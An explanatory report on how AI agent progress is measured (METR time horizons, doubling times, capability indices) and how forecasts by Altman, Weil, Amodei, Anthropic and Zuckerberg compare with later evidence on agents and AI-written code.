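# AI agent progress against developers' expectations, and how to revise forecasts that miss

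## What AI agents are and how their progress is forecast and measured

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a terminal (the text window in which programmers type commands) or other software. Most agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The most capable of these models are built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies, known in the field as developers or labs. Since the start of 2025, developers have given dates for when agents would do office work, write most software or carry out research, and independent forecasters have published their own timelines. Whether they were right depends a good deal on exactly what they said and on what one measures.

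### From chatbot to agent

An employee back from a three-day business trip has to file an expense claim. A chatbot can explain the company's rules if she pastes them in and can add up the amounts she types, but she still has to find the receipts, fill in the form and submit it. An agent with access to her mailbox and the expense software can do the whole job. It searches her mail for receipts, converts the foreign amounts, finds that the hotel invoice is missing, downloads it from the hotel's site, completes the form and submits it.

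The technical difference is that an agent runs in a loop. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, builds its agents by combining a model with a "scaffold", as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The scaffold is a program that gives the model tools. The model writes an action, the scaffold executes it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next action. This repeats until the model finishes or reaches a limit. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, describe the corresponding skill as planning, using tools and working autonomously toward goals over extended periods.

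Small error rates add up in such a loop. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and never repairs a mistake completes a 20-step task only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), so recovering from mistakes matters as much as avoiding them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compares failed runs by two OpenAI models. A 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of 31 failures, while the later o1 did so in 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4, though o1's failures came on harder tasks.

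Rodriguez recalls in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that in late 2023 Anthropic's Claude was a chatbot that could not look things up on the internet. By late 2025, Anthropic said Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build a workplace messaging app.

### Forecasts, targets and hedges

A forecast is a claim about what will probably happen, while a target is a result a company aims for. A hedged claim, which uses a word such as "may" or "could", commits the speaker to little.

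Suppose an executive forecasts that agents will file most of those expense claims by the end of next year, and they file only a tenth. Her forecast was wrong. If she had instead called this her goal, she would have missed her target, but she may have privately given it a one in three chance when she set it, and a company can have good reasons to aim for something it will probably not reach. If she had said only that agents could be filing most of the claims by then, no result would have proved her wrong. A hedge like this is more useful with a stated probability. One outcome cannot refute a claim of 30%, but over many such claims, about 30% should come true.

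A statement needs a quantity, a date, a population and a judge before anyone can score it. "Agents will write most code within a year" leaves all four unclear, so two careful readers can reach opposite verdicts on it. The quantity could be lines of code, finished changes that a team accepts into its product, or hours of programming work. The population could be the speaker's own engineers or every programmer in the world. "Within a year" could mean within twelve months of the interview or by the end of the next calendar year. The judge may be the company that made the claim, using a counting rule it has not published.

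Kwa and colleagues offer a better example. They extended their trend and projected that frontier models would reach a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, here 50%. The forecast specifies a quantity, a range of dates and a population of models, and METR, where most of them worked, is the obvious organization to judge it. They also warned that the trend might change and might not carry over to real work. METR now says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so someone will have to build and time much longer tasks before the forecast can be checked.

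### How the time horizon works

Ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, are poor at tracking long-term trends. Models soon score close to the maximum, and researchers replace the test with a harder one whose scores are not comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes this problem. Kwa and colleagues avoided it by placing every task on a single scale, based on how long a skilled person takes to do it.

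METR first hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on most of a suite of 170 tasks. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a trading simulator with custom code for graphics chips takes eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful human times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. The researchers estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks for which they had no human timing.

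These people were new to each task, so a "two-hour task" is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Somebody who knows the project would often be much quicker. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code.

Agents then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study, and every attempt counts as a pass or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at a level that represents human performance. Finally the researchers fit a curve for each model that relates its success rate to the logarithm of task length:

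logit(p) = b × log2(h50 / t)

Here t is the length of the task in human time, p is the model's chance of success, and h50 is its 50% time horizon. Logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). If t equals h50, the right-hand side is zero, so the odds are even and p is 50%. The slope b is how much the log-odds rise each time the task length halves. METR's version, described in a March post on its modelling assumptions (METR, 2026), uses natural logarithms and a slope β, where b = β × ln 2. A computer searches for the values of h50 and b that make the observed passes and failures most probable.

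Using the logarithm of task length assumes that lengthening a task from 5 to 10 minutes makes it harder for a model by as much as lengthening it from 5 to 10 hours. This is only roughly true. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes.

### From the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon

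Many users would not accept an agent that fails every second time, and METR therefore also publishes an 80% horizon. It follows from the same curve. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, so logit(0.8) = ln(4), or about 1.386. Writing h80 for the task length at which this happens gives

ln(4) = b × log2(h50 / h80), and therefore log2(h50 / h80) = ln(4) / b.

The left-hand side of the second equation is the number of times h80 must double to reach h50, so the 80% horizon is ln(4)/b doublings below the 50% horizon. The steeper the curve (the larger b is), the closer the two horizons are.

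Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, makes a good worked case because its gap was so wide. On METR's original suite it had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. That is 289 minutes against 27, a ratio of 10.7, or 3.4 doublings. Dividing 1.386 by 3.4 gives a b of about 0.4. With that slope the odds of success grow by half each time the task gets half as long:

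| Task length in human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 9 h 38 min | 0.67 to 1 | 40% |
| 4 h 49 min | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 h 25 min | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 1 h 12 min | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 36 min | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 27 min | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, which corresponds to a b between 0.54 and 0.69. The curve for Opus 4.5 was flatter, possibly in part because of how it was fitted. METR explains that failing a few very easy tasks flattens a model's curve, which raises its 50% horizon and lowers its 80% horizon. Until 3 March 2026, a mistake in METR's code also made all the curves slightly too flat, and correcting it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Both horizons come from the same curve, so the 80% figure is not an independent check on the 50% figure.

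Time horizon estimates are also rough. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That same month, METR moved to a revised suite of 228 tasks, which raised its estimate of the model's 50% horizon from 289 minutes to 320. Anyone who scores a forecast against a time horizon has to specify the task suite and success rate.

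A time horizon measures how long a task would take a person, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish much faster than people do. Anthropic's 30 hours of unattended work is machine time, so it cannot go on METR's chart. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5, an OpenAI model of August 2025 with a horizon of about two hours, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

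### Doubling time

The doubling time is how long the time horizon takes to double. With a doubling time of d months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. Small differences in d grow quickly:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | Time to go from 1 hour to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times | 4.3 years |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times | 2.5 years |
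| 3.6 months | 10 times | 102 times | 2.2 years |

METR's chart became famous for its estimate that AI agents' time horizon doubles about every seven months. Kwa and colleagues calculated a doubling time of 207 days for models released between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The estimate depends heavily on the start date. On its revised suite, METR obtained 196 days since 2019 (borrowing older estimates for the earliest models), 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The last rate would multiply the horizon by about 17 in a year, but it rests on few models and a short period. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

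The doubling time can also be used to convert the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons into a delay. The two horizons have grown at almost the same pace. In the original study, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. If that continues, a model line with a gap like that of Opus 4.5 will need 3.4 more doublings before it can do at 80% what it now does at 50%. That would take about two years if each doubling takes seven months, or about 14 months if each takes four. A forecast that agents will "handle five-hour tasks" by some date could therefore be off by that long if it doesn't specify a success rate.

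### The capabilities index

A capabilities index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. Index points have no everyday unit, unlike hours of human work, so a score means little alone. It is more useful to compare the slope, the number of points the best models gain in a year, with that of earlier years. An index measures only what its benchmarks cover. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement.

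### Three things that "agent progress" can mean

Time horizons and capabilities indices both measure benchmark capability, which is what an agent can do on prepared tasks with a clear pass mark. People who talk about agent progress often mean something else, such as success on work that employees delegate to agents, or economic effects on output, revenue, hours worked and jobs.

The work people delegate to agents is messier than benchmark tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, observes that workplace tasks are connected to other tasks and involve other people, and that colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether somebody did the job well. METR tried to measure this messiness with a list of 16 factors. Second Thoughts notes that METR's longer tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 and none exceeded 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between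 9 and 15. One can still estimate a time horizon from the tasks that staff give to agents, though it may differ from the benchmark horizon in both level and growth. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasters should now start from company data of this kind.

Economic effects are even harder to infer from these measurements. The Indian Express points out that METR's chart does not measure how many jobs AI can displace, although investors and executives have read it that way. Bengio and colleagues add that people need time to fit AI systems into the way they work. METR warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation, because the remaining failures may be more complex and take more labor to fix.

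Benchmark results, success on delegated work and labor savings can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose agents pass 80% of hour-long tasks on a benchmark but only 50% of the hour-long tasks that a company's staff delegate. For each delegated task, an employee spends 10 minutes writing instructions and 20 minutes checking the result, and if the agent fails, she does the hour's work herself. The task takes her an average of 10 + 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 60 minutes, the same as without an agent. A forecast of 80% would be right for the benchmark but wrong for delegated work, and a forecast of a smaller payroll would also be wrong. If the success rate on delegated work later rises to 80%, the average time falls to 42 minutes, a saving of 30%. If such tasks fill a quarter of her week, she saves 7.5% of her working time.

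Conversely, companies may get more out of agents in a year when benchmark scores hardly move, because more of their staff have learned which tasks to hand over.

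## Two forecasts for 2025: agents in the workforce and AI-written code

At the start of 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted how agents might change companies' output, an economic effect rather than a benchmark result. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted how much code AI would write. Commentators have since repeated both predictions many times, often in firmer words than the two men used.

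### What Altman and Weil said

In *Reflections*, Altman (2025) wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" during 2025 and that they might "materially change" what companies produce. Just before this, he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident" it knew how to build artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Since he expressed confidence there, his use of "may" about agents looks deliberate.

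The rest of the sentence is hard to score too. "The first" agents could be a handful at two or three firms, and Altman gave no figure for "materially". Auditors often use 5% of a company's profit as a rough threshold for what is material. To raise a company's output by 5%, agents would have to make programmers 50% more productive if they do 10% of the company's work, but only 10% more productive at a software company where they do half of it. An agent that only writes code could therefore fulfil Altman's prediction at a software company and make little difference to an insurer or a hospital.

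Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, was more specific and much more confident. Axios' *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025) quotes him at Davos on 21 January saying that in 2025 ChatGPT would go from answering questions to "doing things in the real world for you". He said agents would soon take over chores such as filling out forms and getting restaurant reservations, and added, "We're going to be able to do that, no question." PYMNTS's *OpenAI Product Chief Says ChatGPT Will Become Agentic in 2025* (2025) reports that he made the same claim in Las Vegas on 11 March, telling his audience that they could have ChatGPT "go off and do a bunch of work".

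Weil left out the "may", but he also claimed less. He predicted what a product would be able to do, so a ChatGPT that books a table fulfills his forecast even if no company's output changes.

### What OpenAI shipped, and the case that the forecast failed

OpenAI did ship agents. TelecomTalk reported that the company's chief financial officer said they were not "vapor ware" and that three were working, although she described the third as still "coming". The two she described as working were Deep Research, which writes research reports, and Operator, which uses the web to book flights, holidays and dinners. In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for ChatGPT's subscribers.

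In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport argues that none of this amounted to what Altman and Weil had promised. He accepts that agents had become impressive at programming. The industry hoped that this skill would carry over to other office work, he writes, but it did not. No other occupation got an equivalent of programming agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. In his best-known example, ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes trying and failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website.

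One failed run doesn't establish a success rate, since an agent that fills in nine forms out of ten would still sometimes fail like this. But Weil had said "no question" about this kind of chore, and few people will trust their forms to a tool that may get stuck on a menu.

Newport also cites two experts whose views differ more than he suggests. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of large language models, told him that the technology behind these agents would never deliver on such promises. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, complained of "overpredictions" and said that "the Decade of the Agent" would be a more accurate label than the year of the agent. Karpathy disagrees with Altman about timing. If he is right, agents will do most of what Weil described, but some years later, whereas Marcus's view implies that developers would need a different technology first.

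Palazzolo and Muppidi, journalists at The Information, reached a similar verdict in *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's Year of Agents?*, calling Altman "overly optimistic". They write that he "expected" agents to join the workforce in 2025, but he had written only that we "may see" this, a weaker claim that could not turn out to be wrong. Weil's examples have also changed in the retelling. Newport mentions paperwork and hotel rooms, while Axios reported forms and restaurants. This change doesn't affect the verdict, since booking a room is about as hard as booking a table.

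### The case that coding agents met it

Newport dates Claude Code and Codex to the years before 2025 and gives them as the reason for the industry's optimism. But Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025, a month after Altman's post, so its success came during the year Altman was forecasting.

That success was large, at least at Anthropic, which develops Claude. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports how many lines of code each of the company's engineers merged into its shared codebase per day. That number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code itself instead of suggesting snippets for people to paste. Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the merged code. In January 2026, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company-wide figure was between 70% and 90%. Something close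 to Altman's prediction happened within the year, if "the first AI agents" may all work in one occupation and "companies" may include AI developers.

Other companies paid for these agents too. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an investor note, puts Claude Code's annual recurring revenue at $2.5 billion. That revenue suggests customers expect to benefit, but it doesn't measure how much more they produce.

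Much of the growth also came after 2025, the year Altman's forecast covered. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents more than doubled between late 2025 and the spring of 2026. (GitHub is where most of the world's programmers store and share their code.)

Anthropic's staff records suggest a similar date. Agents there worked more hours than people for the first time in March 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, which summarizes a study by Anthropic. By August, the interactive agents that employees direct were working six times as many hours as the employees. The gains had also spread beyond programming, with lawyers processing more contracts and the accounts department processing more invoices. This sounds much like agents joining a workforce, although it happened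 three to eight months later than forecast and at the firm most likely to use them.

However, hours are a poor measure of an agent's contribution. The same study found that agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to give instructions, make a decision or approve something. If the sixfold figure includes those waits, each hour of human work came with about 1.2 hours of agent activity (6 × 0.2). Supervision also took up more of the staff's time, with setting up, directing and checking AI systems rising from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

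Newport is therefore right about most office work in 2025 but too dismissive about programming. He does show that Altman's wording led people to expect a general digital employee. The evidence for a material change in output comes mainly from programming, and the most detailed evidence is from a company that sells the product.

### Amodei's forecast in his own words

Amodei's prediction includes numbers and dates, so it looks much easier to score. He made it on 10 March 2025 at a Council on Foreign Relations event, whose transcript is public as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). When the host asked him about jobs, Amodei replied that AI was making the most progress in programming, and that the world was not far from AI writing 90% of the code. "I think we'll be there in three to six months," he said. He added that within twelve months "we may be in a world" where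 AI writes essentially all of it.

Amodei said he thought the AI-written share of code would reach 90% between 10 June and 10 September 2025. He said only that it might reach "essentially all" by 10 March 2026.

He did not predict that programmers would lose their jobs on this schedule. They would still have to specify what a program should do, decide on its overall design and judge whether that design was secure. He expected them to become more productive as long as AI was bad at those tasks. He thought AI would eventually take over those tasks too, but gave no date. Anthropic's own headcount is consistent with his view that programmers would still be needed in the near term. The company had 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026).

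Amodei did not say whose code he meant. He was answering a question about employment in general and spoke of "coding, programming" as a field, so most listeners would have understood him to mean programmers everywhere. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* collects later remarks in which he narrowed the claim. In September 2025 he said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic, and that people had wrongly thought his prediction false because the company had not fired 90% of its engineers. About a month later he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei answered that it was true "on many teams" but not uniformly.

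### Whose code

The share of code written by AI depends heavily on whose code is counted. The broadest figures come from surveys in which programmers estimate their own use of AI. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports that in a survey by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, 90% of respondents used coding agents every week and 47% of the code came from AI. The software firm Sonar surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage those who do, and their answers averaged 42% for 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Sonar's figure includes code that AI "significantly assisted" as well as code it wrote.

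Researchers who examine the code itself have found a smaller share written by AI. Fortune cites a January 2026 study in Science, which estimated that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions US programmers put on GitHub. The percentages were lower in other countries. The researchers did not rely on programmers' memories, but they had to infer from a function's text whether a person wrote it, and they covered only published code in one language.

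Large technology companies report figures between these and Anthropic's. Microsoft's chief executive said in April 2025 that AI was generating about 30% of its code, and Salesforce gave a similar number. Google's Sundar Pichai put the AI-generated share of new code at 50% in the fall of 2025 and 75% on 22 April 2026, with engineers approving the AI's output. If the share not written by AI keeps halving about every six months, as it did between those dates, Google will reach 90% around December 2026. This forecast is uncertain because it relies on only two data points, and the last few percent may well be the hardest to automate.

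### What counts as a share

Even within one company, the share of code written by AI depends on what is counted. Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated that Claude wrote 90% or more of the company's code, a figure that, according to a footnote in *When AI builds itself*, includes scripts and experimental code. The "more than 80%" that Anthropic published for May 2026 covers only merged lines that it can trace to Claude. Anthropic calls this figure conservative because its tracing misses some of Claude's lines, and because some of the remaining code was generated automatically by other software rather than written by people.

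A hypothetical company shows how much such choices change the number. In one month its engineers merge 1,000 lines. An agent wrote 840 of these, although the company's records show only 800. Other software generated 60, and people typed 100. In throwaway scripts and experiments outside the shared codebase, the agent wrote another 950 lines and people wrote 50. The merged lines arrived in 20 changes, 19 of which contain at least some of the agent's work.

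| Counting rule | Calculation | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Merged lines that the records trace to the agent | 800 / 1,000 | 80% |
| All merged lines the agent wrote | 840 / 1,000 | 84% |
| The same, leaving out automatically generated code | 840 / 940 | 89% |
| The same, adding scripts and experiments | 1,790 / 1,940 | 92% |
| Merged changes with any code from the agent | 19 / 20 | 95% |

An executive at this company could truthfully claim either 80% or 95%.

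None of these percentages measures how much less code people write by hand. If programmers write as much as before and agents add nine lines for every line of theirs, the AI share is 90%. Anthropic's published numbers are consistent with something like this. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of it. The remainder, from people and automatic tools, could be as much as 1.6 times the entire output of 2024. Engineers may still be writing much less by hand than they did, with files generated by those tools making up the difference, but the AI share alone isn't enough to tell. Redwood Research also notes that agents make it easy to produce a lot of low-value code, which raises the AI share with little benefit to the company.

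The latest figures add to this puzzle. Anthropic stated in its S-1, the prospectus a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, that Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that an amended version repeats the figure and puts the code merged per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the daily average for 2024. If both figures measure the same code, the remaining tenth, from people and automatic tools, would be up to about 4.5 times as much code per engineer as in 2024, at a company where engineers increasingly "direct and review" instead of writing line by line. Either automatic tools and untraced lines account for most of that remainder, or Anthropic counts contributions differently from lines in the prospectus.

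### Who has checked Anthropic's figure

Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have audited it. The closest thing to an independent check is an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, from about seven months after the forecast. Its author drew on Amodei's public remarks and on private conversations with Anthropic employees. He concluded that AI was writing about 50% of the lines merged across the company, and that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. If every useful piece of code was counted, even scripts that run once, he thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%, but hard to measure.

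This is an informed estimate, not a measurement, because the author did not have the codebase. It is still useful evidence because it separates the two counting rules, which Amodei had not done. Anthropic later drew the same distinction in its footnote, where it said that its leaders' higher figure included scripts and experimental code.

Redwood's author also estimated the size of the error in terms of probability. If "three to six months" meant a median guess of four and a half months, Amodei was implying roughly a 65% chance that the forecast would come true within six months and a 35% chance that it would not. The author had expected a miss and thought he would have earned a little over one "bit" of credit from Amodei. One bit means giving the actual outcome twice the probability Amodei gave it, which here is 70%. The error was therefore moderate. The author was more troubled that Amodei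 later called the prediction "absolutely true", and he advised readers not to put much trust in Amodei's offhand remarks about such figures.

The later numbers are more reliable in some ways, because companies face legal liability for materially false statements in a prospectus, a stronger safeguard than any that applies to an interview. But Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that third parties have not verified several of its operating metrics. The 90% comes from internal records, and the prospectus does not define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, as Infobae points out. Nor does it specify how much of Claude's code is used without human edits. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a high number, because it sells the agent that writes the code.

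Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, calculated what Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code would imply for its researchers' output. Kwa (2026) takes the company's figure as given and assumes that the code is as good as before, so his calculation cannot be used to check the figure.

### How late the 90% forecast ran

The table below measures the delay from 10 September 2025, the end of the six months.

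| Whose code, and how counted | Evidence | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| All programmers | 47% in the survey reported in October 2026 | More than 12 months, and not there yet |
| Google, new code | 75% in April 2026 | More than 7 months at that point |
| Anthropic, merged lines | Above 80% in May 2026, above 90% in September 2026 if "contributions" means merged lines | 8 to 12 months |
| Anthropic, including scripts and experiments | Perhaps near 90% in October 2025 | A month or less, if that estimate is right |
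| Some teams at Anthropic | Around 90% in October 2025 | A month or less |

The row for Anthropic's merged lines is the most informative because it uses the measure the company has published the most detail on. By that measure, reaching 90% took roughly 14 to 18 months instead of three to six. In autumn 2025, Redwood's author guessed nine to 15 months, a much better forecast, though he had seven more months of evidence. His estimate of 50% in October 2025 also fits reasonably well with the more than 80% reported in May.

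The "essentially all" forecast is further behind. If it means 99%, Anthropic as a whole had apparently not reached it by September 2026, six months after Amodei's date. Individuals there had, including Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and said in January 2026 that AI was writing all of his code. But the spokesperson who gave Fortune the company-wide range of 70% to 90% said AI wrote about 90% of Claude Code's own code.

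This forecast has also changed in retelling. In another article that month, Fortune (2026) judged it largely true of Anthropic but not of code overall, because AI was writing about 20% to 40% of the code at most other businesses. That verdict is fair if Anthropic's code is counted broadly. But the article gives Amodei's window as six to nine months and his figure as "up to" 90%. The longer window moves the deadline from September to December 2025, which cuts the delay on merged lines from 8–12 months to 5–9, and a share of 50% would satisfy "up to 90%".

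### Anthropic's date for powerful AI

In the same week as Amodei's talk, Anthropic put a date on something far bigger than code. On 6 March 2025 it sent recommendations to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was preparing a national plan for AI. The submission, Anthropic (2025), defines "powerful AI" by four properties:

- Intellectual abilities "matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners" in most fields, for example mathematics, engineering and biology.
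- The "ability to navigate all interfaces available to a human doing digital work today", such as text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and web browser.
- The ability to "autonomously reason through complex tasks over extended periods", which may be hours, days or even weeks, and to ask for clarification as a highly capable employee would.
- The ability to "interface with the physical world" by controlling laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

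The date is less clear than the definition. Anthropic and Amodei gave four versions of it at about the same time, and they do not expire together:

| Where | What it commits to | When it would prove wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Submission, introduction | Powerful AI "will be built during this Administration" | January 2029 |
| Submission, after the definition | It "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Never, because it gives only an earliest date |
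| Summary on Anthropic's website | "We expect" it in late 2026 or early 2027 | About the end of March 2027 |
| Amodei's talk, 10 March 2025 | Two, three or "maybe four" years, with 70% to 80% confidence | March 2029, though a miss would not refute a 70% claim |

The summary Anthropic published for a general audience gives the firmest near-term date, and people usually mean that version when they say Anthropic expected powerful AI by early 2027. Events could confirm this forecast by the end of December 2026, but it would be too early then to call it wrong.

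Part of the definition can be scored by then, most easily the part about long tasks. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic notes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from the spring of 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. This means that, at a 50% success rate, the model could complete tasks that take a skilled person two working days, so it meets "hours" and arguably "days". METR's current tasks cannot show whether it meets "weeks". If the measure is instead how long the system itself runs, Claude had already passed a day in a 30-hour session that Anthropic reported in 2025. The definition does not specify which measure applies or how often the system must succeed.

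The property about interfaces is testable in principle. A judge could list the hundred programs that office workers use most and give an agent ten ordinary tasks in each. But because of the word "all", failure on a single drop-down menu would be enough to refute the property. Requiring success in 95% of the programs would be more sensible, but that threshold would be the judge's choice, not Anthropic's. A test run in December would also have to use current agents, because Newport's example is from 2025.

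The definition's criterion of controlling equipment is easy to meet as worded. Laboratory robots and machine tools already take instructions from software, so a model that can write and send those instructions has the ability, and one documented run would demonstrate it. The definition doesn't require the model to run a laboratory well, which is harder.

The comparison with Nobel Prize winners cannot be scored as written, because no test uses a Nobel Prize winner's result as its pass mark. Exam questions would be a poor substitute, since the prizes reward finding important problems and solving them first. In mid-2026, Anthropic reported that "large performance gaps" remained in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue, and that people were still better at deciding which problems matter. This is evidence that this part of the forecast had not been met by then.

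### Verdicts

On a strict reading, Altman's and Weil's forecasts came true only if agents were useful across ordinary office work in 2025, while on a generous reading, usefulness in programming or a working product is enough. The strict reading of Amodei's 90% forecast is closer to what he said, since he was talking about the field of programming and mentioned Anthropic only later. The generous reading of his "essentially all" forecast treats it as a possibility, because he said "may".

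| Statement | Strict reading | Generous reading |
|---|---|---|
| Altman: agents may join the workforce and materially change companies' output in 2025 | Missed outside programming | Met at Anthropic, where coding agents raised output during 2025 |
| Weil: ChatGPT will do chores such as forms and reservations in 2025 | Missed, because the agents were too unreliable to take these chores over | Met, because OpenAI shipped agents that attempt them and sometimes succeed |
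| Amodei: AI writes 90% of the code by September 2025 | Missed by more than a year and still unmet | Roughly on time at Anthropic if scripts and experiments count, 8 to 12 months late if only merged lines do |
| Amodei: AI may write essentially all code by March 2026 | Missed, even at Anthropic | Cannot be wrong, because he said only that it might happen |
| Anthropic: powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Open until the end of March 2027, and all four properties must hold | Open until January 2029, with most of the properties enough |

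## Meta's 2026 statement that agents were behind expectations

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, told his staff in 2026 that agents had fallen short of his expectations, whereas Amodei defended his forecast after its date had passed.

### What Zuckerberg said

Mark Zuckerberg spoke at an internal town hall on 2 July 2026, and Reuters heard a recording. Paul and Rozen, in *Exclusive-Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*, quote him as saying that the "trajectory of the agentic development" over at least the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected". He added that Meta's bets on a new company structure "haven't come to fruition yet". He expected Meta to begin seeing more significant benefits from its AI investments within three to six months, or between 2 October 2026 and 2 January 2027.

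Reuters' headline describes agents as "progressing slower than expected", but the sentence Reuters quotes is about acceleration. Suppose agents' time horizon had kept doubling every four months. It would have doubled between March and June. An executive who had expected the doubling time to shrink to two months would have expected the horizon to quadruple, and could truthfully say that progress had not accelerated as expected. Zuckerberg gave no number for what he had expected or for what he saw.

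He also did not say whether "agentic development" meant agents in general, the agents Meta was building, or the work agents were doing inside Meta.

### The plan that relied on faster agents

Meta had some grounds for optimism. Its chief financial officer, Susan Li, said on its January 2026 earnings call that output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025, mostly because of coding agents. Output among the heaviest users of AI coding tools had risen 80% in a year.

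That same month, Zuckerberg and his senior executives met at his compound in Hawaii and drew up Project OT, short for Organisation Transformation. A Reuters investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), reports that AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees under the plan. Executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%, with rounds of layoffs in May and November. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, a summary of the investigation, adds that "pods" of three to five people would replace teams of 10 to 20 specialists. Meta told Reuters that it never meant to cut 60% of its whole workforce and that the scenarios always allowed for moving people to other jobs.

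On 20 May Meta laid off about 10% of its staff, and that month it also moved roughly 7,000 people to AI-focused teams. Some teams shrank by 30% to 40%, according to *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. The night before the layoffs, Zuckerberg called off planning for another round in November.

The plan relied on agents to raise each person's output. If each person produces g times as much as before, a team can lose a share 1 − 1/g of its members and still produce the same amount.

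| Rise in output per person | Largest cut that keeps output level | What the row corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 10% | The May layoffs |
| 30% | 23% | Meta's average gain, as reported in January |
| 43% to 67% | 30% to 40% | The teams Gergely describes |
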